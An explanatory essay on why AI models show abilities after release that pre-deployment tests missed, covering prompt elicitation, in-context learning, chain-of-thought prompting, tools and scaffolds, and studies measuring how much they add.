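# Why AI models show new capabilities after deployment, and why testing before release misses them

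## What does a test before release measure, and what can change afterwards?

In a pre-deployment evaluation, a developer, or an outside group working with the developer, tests an AI model before releasing it. The tests cover what the model can do, from school mathematics to breaking into computer networks, and how it tends to behave. Developers use the results to decide whether to release the model and with which safeguards. After release, users sometimes get the model to do things that no tester saw it do, even though nobody has retrained it.

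### From training to release

A language model is a neural network, a very large set of simple calculating units joined by connections. Each connection has a weight, a number that sets its strength, and the weights determine how the network turns input into output. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey that more than 100 experts helped to prepare, describes how developers set the weights. In pre-training, the developer feeds the network huge amounts of text for weeks or months, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce the network's mistakes, typically in predicting the next word. Post-training adjusts the weights again, using chosen examples and rewards for good answers. Developers typically alternate post-training with tests until they are satisfied with the results, then combine the model with other software to make a product and release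 it.

After release, a model's weights normally stay the same. Lin (2026) notes in *Six misconceptions about large language models* that ordinary use does not change the weights, whatever users type. Developers sometimes release an update with changed weights, but it is not very surprising when a retrained model does new things.

The text that goes into the model varies from one use to the next. A prompt is the input that a user or a program submits. The context window is all the text that the model can read at one time, including instructions, documents and earlier steps of the conversation. Engineers measure it in tokens, which are word pieces. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about language models, lists its context window as 1 million tokens and its maximum output as 128,000 tokens.

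The model only produces output such as text. For it to act, somebody has to write a scaffold, a program that carries out the commands in the model's output, adds the results to the context window and calls the model again. A model that pursues a task over many steps in this loop is called an agent. Each step costs money, so whoever runs the agent usually sets a token budget, a limit on how much text it can read and write on one task before the scaffold stops it.

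Suppose a developer tests a coding assistant in a chat with no tools. A tester pastes in a faulty program, asks for a repair and grades the one reply. The assistant repairs four programs out of ten. A month after release, a customer connects the same model to a terminal, which lets it run commands on a computer, and to a notebook, a file whose contents the scaffold puts back into the context window at the start of each session. The assistant can now run the faulty program, read the error message and try again.

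| Part of the set-up | In the test | After release |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Fixed by training | The same |
| Prompt | One standard question | Whatever customers write |
| Tools | None | A terminal |
| Token budget | One reply | Hours of attempts |
| Memory | Empty at every question | A notebook that grows |

### A score belongs to a configuration

Only one row of that table stays the same. The tester measured one configuration of weights, prompt, tools, budget and memory, and the customer is running a different one. Lin therefore argues that evaluators should test the deployed configuration and report the prompts, tools, memory and workflow under which each ability appeared.

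Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026), in *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone*, write the behaviour of a deployed system as B = f(M, S, C), where M is the weights, S is the scaffolding (which for them includes prompt and memory) and C is the context, such as who the users are and who supervises. They imagine two medical services built on identical weights. One passes a question about a drug interaction straight to the model and returns the first answer. The other makes the model ask about the patient's history, medicines and allergies before it recommends anything. The two services behave differently, and no test of the weights alone could show the difference. The paper is about alignment, roughly whether a system behaves as people intend, but the same reasoning applies to abilities.

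A scaffold's effect depends on the model, so testers have to measure the two together rather than test the bare model and add a standard allowance for the scaffold. Vishwarupe and colleagues ran three leading models in four scaffolds, producing 180 transcripts. Coders who did not know which scaffold was in use rated how well the answers helped a user to check them. The same scaffold raised one model to the top of the scale and made no measurable difference to another.

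Results also depend on how people use the model. Lin describes a randomised trial from 2024 in which doctors with access to the model GPT-4 scored only 2 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning than doctors with conventional resources, a difference that chance could explain. GPT-4 working alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors with conventional resources. A later trial used the same cases and scoring, but the doctor and the AI assessed each case separately before the AI wrote a synthesis. Accuracy reached 82–85%, against 75% with conventional resources. Lin writes that the workflow had changed but the model had not. A comparison across two trials is weaker evidence than one within a single trial, but the first result seems a poor measure of what GPT-4 could contribute.

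In its system card of June 2026 (the document in which a developer reports its tests), Anthropic presents Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 as "two configurations" of one new model. Fable 5 is for general use and has additional safeguards that block work in areas such as biology and cybersecurity. Mythos 5 goes to a small number of trusted partners with the relevant safeguards lifted. According to *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*, filters screened every prompt sent to Fable 5, and a flagged prompt was either refused or answered by the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. Some of the tests run by outsiders therefore measured a mixture of two models and a filter.

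The number of configurations also grows after testing ends. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in early September 2026, and on 29 September it added an appendix to the system card about "dots", always-on agents that run on the same model (OpenAI, 2026). Outside customers who build their own agents on a released model have no system card to update.

### Three ways for an ability to appear

People who describe a capability as "appearing after deployment" may mean any of three things, and the coding assistant can illustrate each.

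One kind of new capability is an unelicited ability, which the weights supported all along but nobody had found a way to bring out. Suppose a user discovers that the assistant, still in the bare chat, repairs six programs out of ten when the prompt tells it to trace the value of every variable before proposing a fix. The tester could have got that result on the day of the test by using the same prompt. Evaluators call the effort to bring out a model's full ability elicitation, and in this example it fell short. Bengio and colleagues report a real case in which models became much better at adding large numbers once people prompted them to work step by step.

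Connecting the terminal gives the larger system an ability that the model alone lacks. Without the terminal, the model cannot see the error message that a program gives when it runs, however the prompt is worded. Lin's example is FreshQA, a benchmark of factual questions. GPT-4's accuracy on it rose by 32.6–49.0% when a program retrieved relevant material and put it in the prompt, with no change to the weights. When an answer depends on events after training, the weights do not contain it, so better elicitation of the model alone would not have helped.

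A system can also learn abilities through use. After three weeks, the notebook records how the customer's software fits together and which repairs have already failed, and the assistant now fixes faults it couldn't fix in the first week with the same terminal and budget. A tester with a fresh copy and every tool would not see this ability, because it depends on a history. This kind of learning need not change the weights. Lin separates three places where a system can hold information: the weights, the context window, and external stores such as files and user profiles. A system can learn in the context window, where a few worked examples may be enough to improve performance on a task, or in external stores such as the notebook. Some systems also update their weights from experience.

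These categories overlap somewhat. A terminal is of little use to a model that cannot interpret error messages, so the system's new ability depends partly on an old one in the weights. Most cases can still be sorted by what the tester would have needed in order to see the ability before release. Needing a better prompt or a larger budget suggests that the ability was unelicited. Needing extra equipment suggests that it belongs to the system, and needing a period of use suggests that it was learned.

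### Emergence with scale

All three differ from what researchers usually mean by "emergent abilities". *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei et al., 2022) uses the term for abilities that larger models have and smaller ones lack. It compares separate models trained at different scales, not a single model before and after its release. For example, on a test of short arithmetic problems, such as adding three-digit numbers, versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero until they reached 13 billion parameters, where the score jumped well above chance.

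According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), Schaeffer and colleagues argued in 2023 that such jumps may be artefacts of all-or-nothing scoring, since smoother measures show steady improvement with scale. Wei and colleagues had already acknowledged that this kind of scoring can hide gradual progress, but they thought it was at best a partial explanation, because jumps also occur on many classification tasks.

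Researchers have since used "emergent" more broadly. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025) points out that some studies call an ability emergent merely because nobody explicitly trained the model for it. Bengio and colleagues give improvement in adding large numbers as an example of an emergent capability, though a change of prompt caused it. When considering what happens after release, it is better to distinguish emergence from improvements caused by a change of prompt.

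Whether a prompting technique helps can depend on the size of the model, however. In the experiments that Wei and colleagues collected, prompting a model to write out intermediate steps beat ordinary prompting only once models reached around 100 billion parameters. A technique that failed on a small model may therefore work on its larger successor. Wei and colleagues also observe that we probably do not know the full range of tasks that existing language models can perform when given a few examples in the prompt. The same applies to any model on the day of its release.

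### What a success shows, and what a failure shows

Evaluators distinguish a system's capability, which is what it can do under some realistic set of conditions, from its propensity, which is what it tends to do when it has the choice. A system can score poorly because it lacks the capability or because its propensities lead it to perform badly. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a system that is very good at assigning staff to tasks but has a bias about gender or age. It will make poor assignments, even though it can make excellent ones when those factors are absent.

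Capability and propensity affect the chance of success differently. For capability, a standard model from educational testing gives that chance as σ(a(θ − b)), where θ is the system's ability, b is the task's difficulty, a sets how sharply the chance rises, and σ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. The chance is one half when ability equals difficulty, and more ability never lowers it. For propensity, Romero-Alvarado and colleagues multiply two such curves, one rising and one falling, so success is likely only when the propensity is neither too weak nor too strong. Suppose a system that prefers red has to pick the pot with more money. If the red pot holds $100 and the blue one $101, even a slight preference for red makes it choose wrongly. If the blue pot holds $200, the system can have a much stronger preference and still choose correctly. The failure in the first case is not evidence that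 the system cannot compare 100 with 101. Across six families of models, capability and propensity together predicted results better than either alone.

This matters after release because a change in tendency can be mistaken for a new ability. If the coding assistant usually returns its first draft, a customer who instructs it to check every repair may see its success rate jump.

Refusals are the clearest case, because a refusal on a test looks like a failure. OpenAI trains its models to refuse some requests that could serve either harmful or legitimate ends. *GPT 6 Astra: The System Card, Alignment and What Comes Next* quotes a passage from the GPT-6 Astra card in which the company explains that it counts such refusals as successes, to get "a conservative upper bound on performance". This correction doesn't make up for a missing tool or a clumsy prompt. The resulting figure is therefore an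 upper bound on what the tested configuration would have scored without refusals, and a better configuration might exceed it.

A success is therefore stronger evidence about capability than a failure. If the assistant repairs a program once under fair conditions, it can repair that program, even if it fails on later attempts. If it doesn't repair the program, the tester learns only that this configuration failed on this occasion. Repeating the failed trial reduces the doubt at a calculable rate, but only about that configuration. The capability of a set of weights is its best score over all realistic configurations. Testers try only some of these, so the measured score is a lower bound. Trying more configurations can raise it but never lower it, which is why the user's six out of ten does not contradict the tester's four.

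Test conditions are not always fair. Bengio and colleagues describe models that had seen test questions during training, and multiple-choice tests that a model can pass by using shortcuts. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, cites studies in which paraphrasing a question, or changing the names in an arithmetic problem, drastically changed scores. A single success also doesn't show how reliably a model can do a task. So a test can overstate how useful a model will be in daily work and still understate what a determined user could get it to do.

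For most products, overstating what a model can do is a more serious testing error than missing something it can do. The reverse is true for dangerous capabilities, because the developer wants to show that the model can't do something, such as give a novice real help with a biological weapon. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), a research agenda, concludes that current tests are generally not yet sufficient to rule out a given harmful capability.

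## How can a model with fixed weights learn something new from its prompt?

A model with fixed weights can still give different outputs for different inputs, just as a pocket calculator does although its circuits never change. In-context learning occurs when the context window contains information about a task, such as a few solved examples, and the model does the task better because of it. The improvement lasts only as long as the information stays in the window.

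Almost all large language models are transformers, networks that process text in layers. The model turns each token into a list of numbers, and in every layer an operation called attention updates each token's list with information from the tokens before it. One run through all the layers, called a forward pass, produces one new token. The model computes the lists afresh for each prompt, so they can hold information that the weights do not, such as the rule behind the examples that a user has just typed in.

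### Solved examples in the prompt

*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) introduced GPT-3, an OpenAI model with 175 billion weights, and tested it in three ways. The zero-shot prompt held only an instruction. The one-shot prompt added one solved example, and the few-shot prompt added as many as would fit in the 2,048-token context window, typically 10 to 100. On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, GPT-3 answered 64.3% correctly in the zero-shot condition, 68.0% in the one-shot condition and 71.2% in the few-shot condition.

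Solved trivia questions probably helped by showing what kind of answer was wanted, since they could hardly have supplied the facts needed for the next question. In other tasks, the examples contain the essential information. GPT-3 could use an invented word in a sentence after seeing a single definition. In *Neither Stochastic Parroting nor AGI* (Bonial, Torgbi and Tayyar Madabushi, 2025), a model given the prompt "1 + 3 = 5; 7 + 12 = 20; 8 + 3 =" answers 12. The rule is to add the two numbers and then add one, which the model could only have learned from the examples.

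Even with few-shot prompting, GPT-3 struggled to judge whether one statement follows from another and to answer questions on some reading comprehension tests. When examples did help, they often helped larger models more, so a test without examples would tend to underestimate the largest models' abilities the most.

Brown and colleagues deliberately left open whether GPT-3 learns a new task from the examples in its prompt or recognises one from its training data. The difference matters to testers because if models only recognise tasks, the training data limits what a prompt can bring out, but if they can learn new ones, users can give them tasks that nobody has ever written down.

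### Recognising which task is meant

*An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021) develops the idea of recognition. In its example, the prompt states that Albert Einstein was German and Mahatma Gandhi was Indian, then breaks off after "Marie Curie was". GPT-3 gives the highest probability to "Polish". The prompt never uses the word "nationality", and "a physicist" would also be true, but the examples make nationality the more likely subject.

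Xie and colleagues call the hidden subject a concept, and write the model's prediction as an average over all the concepts that might be in play:

p(output | prompt) = Σ p(output | concept, prompt) × p(concept | prompt)

The sum runs over the concepts (in the paper it is an integral, because the concepts form a continuous range). The second factor is the probability of each concept given the prompt. Suppose nationality and occupation start out equally probable, and each example fits nationality four times as well as occupation. After one example the odds are 4 to 1 in favor of nationality, and after five they are 1,024 to 1. Nationality then dominates the average, and the model behaves as if it had been told the task.

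Prompts look unlike training text, since no ordinary biography jumps from "German" to "Mahatma Gandhi". Even so, Xie and colleagues prove that predictions become as good as possible with enough examples, as long as each example carries more information about the task than the odd format destroys. Their proof assumes a simplified kind of language, a model that fits its training data perfectly, and a task that belongs to the family of concepts in that data.

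Real models seem to follow this account only loosely. *AutoElicit* (2024) cites evidence that language models violate a mathematical condition that any truly Bayesian learner has to meet. Some experiments that Bonial and colleagues describe are also hard to explain as recognition. Models labelled film reviews as positive or negative, and when researchers swapped the two labels in the examples, or replaced them with "Foo" and "Bar", the models used the new labels. A model may well recognise that it is sorting reviews by sentiment, but it has to learn from the prompt that "Foo" goes with praise.

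### Running a learning algorithm inside the forward pass

In *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?*, Garg, Tsipras and colleagues (2022) trained a small transformer, with 9.5 million weights, on sequences of numbers instead of text. Each sequence followed a random rule that multiplied each of an input's 20 numbers by its own hidden coefficient and added up the results. The prompt listed some inputs with their outputs, and the transformer had to predict the output for a new input.

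They then gave the network rules it had never seen. Always guessing zero would give an error of about 1. The network's error was 0.02 after 20 examples, the fewest that can determine 20 coefficients, and 0.0006 after 40. Memory can't explain this, because even the best match among the 32 million sets of coefficients it saw in training would have left an error of about 0.2. Its weights must contain some general method for working out coefficients from examples.

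A smaller case shows how fixed weights can hold such a method. The rule is "output = w × input", where w is unknown. The prompt contains two examples (input 1 gives 2, and input 2 gives 4), and the model has to find the output for input 3.

An ordinary learning program could use gradient descent, the method by which developers train neural networks. It starts with a guess, measures the error, and moves the guess in the direction that reduces the error. Let the first guess be w = 0, and let the error be the squared error, halved and averaged over the two examples. The slope of the error at w = 0 is

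½ × [(0 − 2) × 1 + (0 − 4) × 2] = −5

With a step size of 0.4, the new guess is w = 0 − 0.4 × (−5) = 2, and the prediction for input 3 is 2 × 3 = 6. (I.e. one step is enough here because 0.4 happens to be the ideal step size. With a smaller one the program would need several steps.)

Attention can reach the same 6 without storing w anywhere. For each earlier token, an attention layer computes a key and a value, and for the current token it computes a query. It multiplies each key by the query, multiplies the result by the value, and adds everything up. Suppose that training has set the weights so that each example's input serves as the key, its output as the value and the new input as the query, and so that the layer multiplies the total by 0.2, which is the step size divided by the number of examples. The layer then computes

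0.2 × [2 × (1 × 3) + 4 × (2 × 3)] = 0.2 × (6 + 24) = 6

Gradient descent and attention compute the same sum in different orders. Gradient descent adds up the examples to get w = 2 and then multiplies by 3, while attention multiplies by 3 before adding. If the user changes the examples so that 1 gives 3 and 2 gives 6, the same layer with the same weights produces 9, so it has "learned" to triple instead of double.

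In *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022) proved the general version, that one layer of this simplified "linear" attention can carry out one step of gradient descent on the examples in the prompt. To check whether training finds this solution by itself, they trained single layers on random regression problems. After a correction for scale, the resulting weights approximately matched the ones they had worked out by hand. Networks with several layers did better than plain gradient descent with one step per layer, and a slightly improved form of gradient descent described them well.

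It is unclear how much of this carries over to large language models. Standard attention also passes the products of keys and queries through the softmax, a function that turns them into shares that add up to one. *Towards Understanding How Transformers Learn In-context Through a Representation Learning Lens* (2023) argues that the link to gradient descent therefore departs from the transformers people use. Von Oswald and colleagues found a weaker match with softmax and expect their account to explain only part of in-context learning.

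The two accounts are compatible to some extent. Training gives the model a procedure for learning from the prompt, but the procedure works best on material like the training data. One of the simplest in-context skills is continuing a pattern of random tokens that appeared earlier in the prompt. Bonial and colleagues cite a 2025 finding that models do this less well when the tokens were rare in training. I think testers should measure how well a model learns as well as which tasks it can already do. Nobody could check Garg and colleagues' network on every possible rule, but a curve of its error against the number of examples describes it well.

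### Writing out the steps

A forward pass has a fixed number of layers, which limits how many steps of a calculation can build on one another. Suppose a model must decide whether a long string of digits contains an odd number of 1s. A person would go along the string and keep track of whether the count of 1s so far is odd or even. *Ask, and it shall be given* (Qiu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) cites a proof that transformers cannot do this for strings of arbitrary length if they have to answer immediately.

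The limit disappears if the model writes down the running answer after each digit. Every token it writes goes back into the context window, so the next forward pass can start from the latest result. Writing a hundred tokens of intermediate steps gives the model a hundred passes in sequence. Getting a model to write out these steps before its answer is called chain-of-thought prompting.

Researchers first got models to reason step by step by putting worked solutions into few-shot examples. In *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022) replaced the examples with one sentence, "Let's think step by step." With text-davinci-002, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained further to follow instructions, adding this sentence raised accuracy from 17.7% to 78.7% on MultiArith, a set of multi-step school math problems, and from 10.4% to 40.7% on GSM8K, a harder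 set. Prompts with eight worked examples instead scored higher, at 93.0% and 48.7%.

"Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners" appeared in May 2022, when the GPT-3 family had been in use for about two years. The 61-point gain on MultiArith came from text-davinci-002, a much newer model, so the original GPT-3 is a fairer test of what had gone unnoticed in that time. Adding "Let's think step by step" to the prompt raised the original model's score from 3.3% to 19.0%, and worked examples raised it to 44.3%. Eight examples with answers but no working raised it to only 8.1%. A tester in 2020 who used the best-known method of the day would therefore have recorded about 8% for a model that could reach 44% with the same weights. Somebody could have found this sooner, because Reynolds and McDonell suggested asking for a solution in steps in 2021, though according to the paper they did not measure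 the effect across a range of tasks.

The exact words mattered a great deal. Kojima and colleagues tried sixteen sentences on text-davinci-002, including these:

| Sentence added before the answer | Correct on MultiArith |
|---|---|
| None | 17.7% |
| Let's think step by step. | 78.7% |
| Let's solve this problem by splitting it into steps. | 72.2% |
| Let's think | 57.5% |
| The answer is after the proof. | 45.7% |
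| Don't think. Just feel. | 18.8% |
| It's a beautiful day. | 13.1% |

Some gains on other tests had little to do with reasoning. In Coin Flip, the model must say whether a coin is still heads up after several people have or have not turned it over. Without step-by-step working, it scored 12.8% when one phrase introduced the final answer and 53.8% when another did. Guessing between yes and no should get about half right, so the 12.8% must mostly reflect answers in the wrong form. Step-by-step working still helped, raising the scores to 91.4% and 87.8%. On StrategyQA, a test of commonsense questions, the gain depended entirely on the phrase. Step-by-step working raised the score from 12.7% to 54.8% with one phrase but lowered it slightly, from 54.3% to 52.3%, with the other.

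Users now rarely need to add a sentence asking the model to reason step by step, because developers have built the technique into post-training. What Bonial and colleagues call "thinking models" generate a reasoning trace without being prompted to. Testers still have to decide how many tokens such a model may generate.

### What a prompt can do in principle

Qiu and colleagues prove that there is a transformer of finite size that can compute any computable function, provided it can write as much working as it likes. A computable function is one that some computer program can calculate, given enough time and memory. For each function, there is a finite prompt that makes the transformer compute it correctly for every input, with no change to the transformer's weights. Computer scientists call a system with this range Turing-complete.

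The proof builds by hand a transformer that is in effect a general-purpose computer, with the prompt as its software. The prompt contains a program in a very simple machine language, whose instructions are to move along one of two tapes, write a 0 or a 1, or jump to another instruction depending on the digit on the tape. The transformer carries out one instruction at a time and records each step in its chain of thought, from which it can reconstruct the state of the tapes. A calculation that takes t steps on a Turing machine, the standard theoretical model of a computer, needs at most on the order of t × log t steps in the chain of thought, which is reasonably efficient.

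The theorem does not describe GPT-3 or any other trained model. Qiu and colleagues chose the weights themselves, and training on text need not produce anything similar. They assume exact arithmetic, whereas real hardware rounds, and a form of attention that uses only the highest-scoring tokens. They also let the model write as many intermediate steps as it needs, while real models have an output limit. Perhaps most important, the prompt has to contain the program, so whoever writes it must already know how to solve the problem. The theorem therefore gives no reason to expect that a short phrase will make a chatbot solve a problem that nobody understands.

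The theorem shows that a model with finite, fixed weights need not have a finite, fixed list of tasks it can do.

### From a few examples to a whole book

The size of the context window limits what a prompt can teach. *Selecting Demonstrations for Many-Shot In-Context Learning via Gradient Matching* (2025) traces the growth of these windows from 2,048 tokens in GPT-3 to 128,000 in GPT-4o. In 2024, Agarwal and colleagues used the extra room for many-shot learning, which puts hundreds or thousands of examples in one prompt, and found that it substantially outperformed few-shot prompting on a variety of tasks. Golchin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Compute-Optimal Many-Shot In-Context Learning*, describe windows of up to several million tokens. People often fill them with randomly picked examples, but Golchin and colleagues got better results, with little extra computation, by choosing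 the examples more carefully. A model's many-shot score therefore may not be the best it can do with that window.

Adding more examples to a prompt helps with some tasks but not others. *Can Long-Context Language Models Subsume Retrieval, RAG, SQL, and More?* (2024) reports that Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro became steadily more accurate on a dialogue task and on questions about dates as the number of examples grew. Extra examples did not help on some tasks that need more reasoning, such as tracking objects through a series of swaps.

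The best-known test of learning from a long prompt uses Kalamang, a language of the Karas Islands in West Papua. It is almost absent from the web, so a model can learn very little of it in training. The test supplies a grammar book, a word list and 375 sentences with English translations (*Cartridges*, 2025). Google reported in 2024 that Gemini 1.5, with these materials in its context window, translated into Kalamang about as well as a person who had studied them.

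It is less clear what the models learn from. *Testing the Limits of Machine Translation from One Book* (2025) gave GPT-4.1 different parts of the material and measured the quality of its translations:

| Material in the prompt | Translation score |
|---|---|
| None | 17.4 |
| Grammar book only | 44.7 |
| Translated sentences only | 56.7 |
| Both | 58.2 |

Adding the grammar book to the sentences raised the score by 1.5 points, which is within the margin of error of about 3. The book also contains translated sentences, which *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language* (2024) separates from the explanations. *Reinforcement Learning Elicits Contextual Learning of Unseen Language Translation* (2026) reports that a 2025 study found models rely on the sentences and make little use of the explanations. The improvement from 17.4 is real learning from the prompt, but it looks more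 like learning from examples than studying a textbook. The 2026 paper also trains models to use such materials better, so developers can apparently improve learning from a prompt as they can other skills.

*CL-bench* (2026) is a harder test of this skill. Its 1,899 tasks depend on knowledge absent from training, such as the rules of an unfamiliar system, and the prompt supplies that knowledge. In the first results, from February 2026, the best model, GPT-5.1, solved 23.7% of the tasks, though developers have released much stronger models since. *Agentic Context Learning with Self-Discovered Specification* (2026) tried twelve existing methods for improving on this benchmark and found that they gained little over putting the whole text in the prompt. Unlike in the story of the magic sentence, people can look for a better technique and not find one.

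### Does dependence on the prompt make abilities predictable?

Wei and colleagues argued that nobody can predict emergent abilities by extrapolating from smaller models, which raises the possibility that dangerous abilities could appear without warning. In 2023, Lu and colleagues replied in *Are Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models just In-Context Learning?* that most of these supposed abilities are just in-context learning.

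As Bonial and colleagues restate it, Lu and colleagues' argument starts with base models, which have only been pre-trained. Base models fail the benchmark tasks when the prompt contains no examples, but solve many of them when it includes some. Instruction-tuned models, which developers have trained further to follow instructions, need no examples. But in about 1,000 experiments, the tasks they solved overlapped heavily with those that models can solve through in-context learning. Lu and colleagues infer that instruction tuning lets a model use an instruction in much the same way as a set of examples. In-context learning becomes more powerful with scale, so larger models can solve more tasks.

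If this is right, models have no hidden reasoning ability that might operate without being prompted. In-context learning improves fairly predictably with scale, so developers can anticipate new abilities. People can also control it, because the prompt specifies the task.

Three members of the same group, Bigoulaeva, Tayyar Madabushi and Gurevych, followed this up in *The Inherent Limits of Pretrained LLMs* (2025). They instruction-tuned 90 models and compared their results with those of the base models. The tuned models tended to do well without examples in the prompt on the same tasks where the base models did well with examples. They conclude that pre-training data limits both kinds of model. The correlation is good evidence of a shared mechanism, but it doesn't show that tuning adds nothing. The models were also small by today's standards, mostly with 7 or 13 billion weights, and they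 came before developers began to train models heavily on reasoning. Bonial and colleagues explicitly exclude agents and systems with tools from their claims.

The same premise can also lead to a more worrying conclusion. If abilities depend on the prompt, a test score is only a lower bound on them. Kojima and colleagues thought their result hinted at "untapped and understudied" capabilities in existing models. If in-context learning explains most of what models can do, there may be many more such results to find.

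I think Lu and colleagues make the stronger case about what a model does unprompted, at least for the text-only models they studied. The need for a prompt is somewhat reassuring about that, but much less so about what other people could get the model to do. After release, customers write the prompts and so have that control. In an agent, much of the prompt has no human author, because web pages, error messages and the agent's own notes fill the context window.

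Because of the correlation that Bigoulaeva and colleagues found, testers can roughly forecast a tuned model's performance with little effort from the base model's score with examples. But this forecast has a similar weakness, because it depends on the examples used. A tester in 2020 who fully accepted Lu and colleagues' theory, but had not thought of writing out the working, would still have forecast something near GPT-3's 8.1% on MultiArith and missed the 44.3% it could reach with the working written out.

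Bonial and colleagues, who take the reassuring side in this dispute, still advise testers to try several wordings of each prompt and report how much the scores vary. That seems like good advice, though a narrow spread is only weak evidence that other wordings would score similarly. With the three irrelevant sentences that Kojima and colleagues tried, the model scored between 13.1% and 17.5%, and a tester who had stopped there would have thought its score very stable.

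## How much do tools and scaffolds add to a released model?

Customers usually can't change a released model's weights, but they can write their own scaffold (often called a harness) for it. Studies that changed the scaffold but not the model have found effects ranging from nothing measurable to nearly 50 percentage points.

### The agent loop

Suppose the coding assistant has to repair a program that crashes for some customers. In a chat, the model reads the code and writes one reply. In an agent loop, the model outputs a command to run the program. The scaffold runs it, adds the error message to the context window and calls the model again. The model then outputs a command to open the file named in the error message, then one to change a line, then one to run the tests. If a test fails, the scaffold adds that result too. The loop ends when the model submits an answer or the budget runs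 out.

Wang, Zhao and Ding (2026), in *MedicalHarness*, describe a scaffold as three procedures, C, U and T. In each round of the loop,

c = C(s), a ~ π(· | c), (o, s′) ~ U(s, a)

The state of the task, s, includes the history, the files and the remaining budget. C selects the text c that goes into the context window, and the model, π, produces an action a. U carries out the action and returns an observation o (such as an error message) and a new state s′. T checks whether to stop. Only π depends on the weights, so rewriting C, U or T produces a different agent from the same model.

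By default, a language model takes in one piece of text and outputs another. Davidson, Denain and colleagues note in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023) that this works poorly for some tasks, such as those that involve trial and error, many subtasks or stored memories.

The loop also gives the model a chance to correct mistakes. Suppose a job has ten steps and the model gets each one right 90% of the time. Without feedback, it completes the job about 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰). If every mistake produces an error message and the model gets one more try, also with a 90% chance of success, each step succeeds 99% of the time and the whole job about 90% of the time. Real gains are smaller, because many mistakes produce no error message and a model that fails a step once is more likely to fail it again. Still, a model that looks unreliable in single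 answers may be fairly reliable in a loop.

A scaffold can also hinder the model. The model keeps nothing between calls except what the scaffold puts back into the context window, as Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) stress in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*. On a long task, the scaffold has to drop or summarize old text. If the summary leaves out which file contains a bug, for example, the model has to find that file again.

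Scaffolds vary a lot in complexity. ReAct, a standard design, has the model alternate between reasoning and acting in a simple loop. mini-swe-agent implements such a loop in about 100 lines of code, with a command line as the only tool. More complex scaffolds make the model write a plan first, or run several copies of the model and have some rate the actions that others propose.

### Compute-equivalent gain

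Ten points on a math test and ten points on a trivia test may represent very different amounts of progress. To compare techniques across tests, Davidson and colleagues converted each improvement into the amount of extra training that would have had the same effect. They call this the compute-equivalent gain:

compute-equivalent gain = C′ / C

C is the computing power used to train the model. C′ is the computing power a developer would need to train a model to the same score without the technique. Suppose a model trained with 10²⁴ operations scores 40% on a test, and 50% once it can use a search engine. If a model without the search engine would need 5 × 10²⁴ operations of training to score 50%, the search engine's compute-equivalent gain is 5.

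Toolformer, for example, is a model with 6.7 billion weights that its developers fine-tuned (trained briefly a second time) to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools. It beat GPT-3 on tests of factual knowledge, math and dates. Training GPT-3 took about 3.1 × 10²³ operations, some 20 times as many as the 1.5 × 10²² or so used to train Toolformer. On those tests, learning to use tools therefore helped at least as much as a 20-fold increase in training computation would have. The fine-tuning used about 0.1% as much computation as the original training. Toolformer did not improve significantly on translation, although its tools included a translation system.

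Davidson and colleagues sorted the techniques into five kinds, which they call post-training enhancements. The table gives one example of each:

| Kind | Example | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost, as a share of training | Cost of each use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tools | WebGPT, a model fine-tuned to use a web browser | Over 13 on one set of questions | About 0.01% | Unchanged |
| Prompting | Writing out the steps | Over 9 on many tests | None | 10 times |
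| Scaffolding | LATS, an agent that searches through possible actions | Over 10 on a coding test | None | About 80 times |
| Choice of solution | A second model picks the best of 100 answers | Over 26 on a math test | About 0.05% | 200 times |
| Data | Fine-tuning on coding puzzles that the model wrote and a program checked | Over 22 on a coding test | About 0.04% | Unchanged |

Most of the techniques they examined had a gain above 5, and fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% of the original training. They estimated the computing cost of training GPT-4 at around $50 million, so 1% would be $500,000 and 0.01% would be $5,000. Many more people can afford those sums than can afford to train a leading model. Any customer can use prompts and scaffolds, but fine-tuning changes the weights, so it is available only to people who have them or whose provider offers it as a service.

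These figures are rough estimates from 2023. Davidson and colleagues took results from other papers rather than running experiments, and those papers' authors had reasons to choose tests on which their technique did well. Toolformer and GPT-3 also differ in more than size and tools, which makes that comparison noisier. Writing out the steps gave especially high estimates with PaLM, a Google model whose largest version had too little training for its size, and estimates from newer models were much lower. The ratio can also be large because extra training hardly helps on a given test. One estimate for a math benchmark was 1.2 million, and Davidson and colleagues say some of these numbers seem implausibly high.

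For agents, the measure often can't be calculated. No amount of training lets a model load a web page if nothing connects it to the web, so there is no C′ to put in the formula. Davidson and colleagues suggested comparing one agent with another instead, and later studies have mostly done that.

### Four measurements

In March 2024, METR, an organization that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, published an experiment on how much effort it takes to improve an agent. It ran versions of GPT-4 on 195 tasks, including programming, repairing servers and answering hard questions. With a basic scaffold, the base version of GPT-4, which had only pre-training, succeeded on 5% of the tasks. The version OpenAI had released by June 2023 succeeded on 30%. METR puts the gain from OpenAI's post-training at 26 points (the percentages above are rounded), about the same as the gain from replacing GPT-3.5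 Turbo with GPT-4 in METR's best scaffold.

METR then tried to improve the released version by adding tools, adjusting the prompts and training a second model on 8,947 human ratings to pick the best of eight possible actions at every step. Success rose to 38%, a gain of 8 points that chance could explain. This is the relevant gain for a model with fixed weights, because customers could not have done OpenAI's post-training themselves. The 26-point gain from post-training shows how much a test can underestimate a model if it is run before the developer has finished training.

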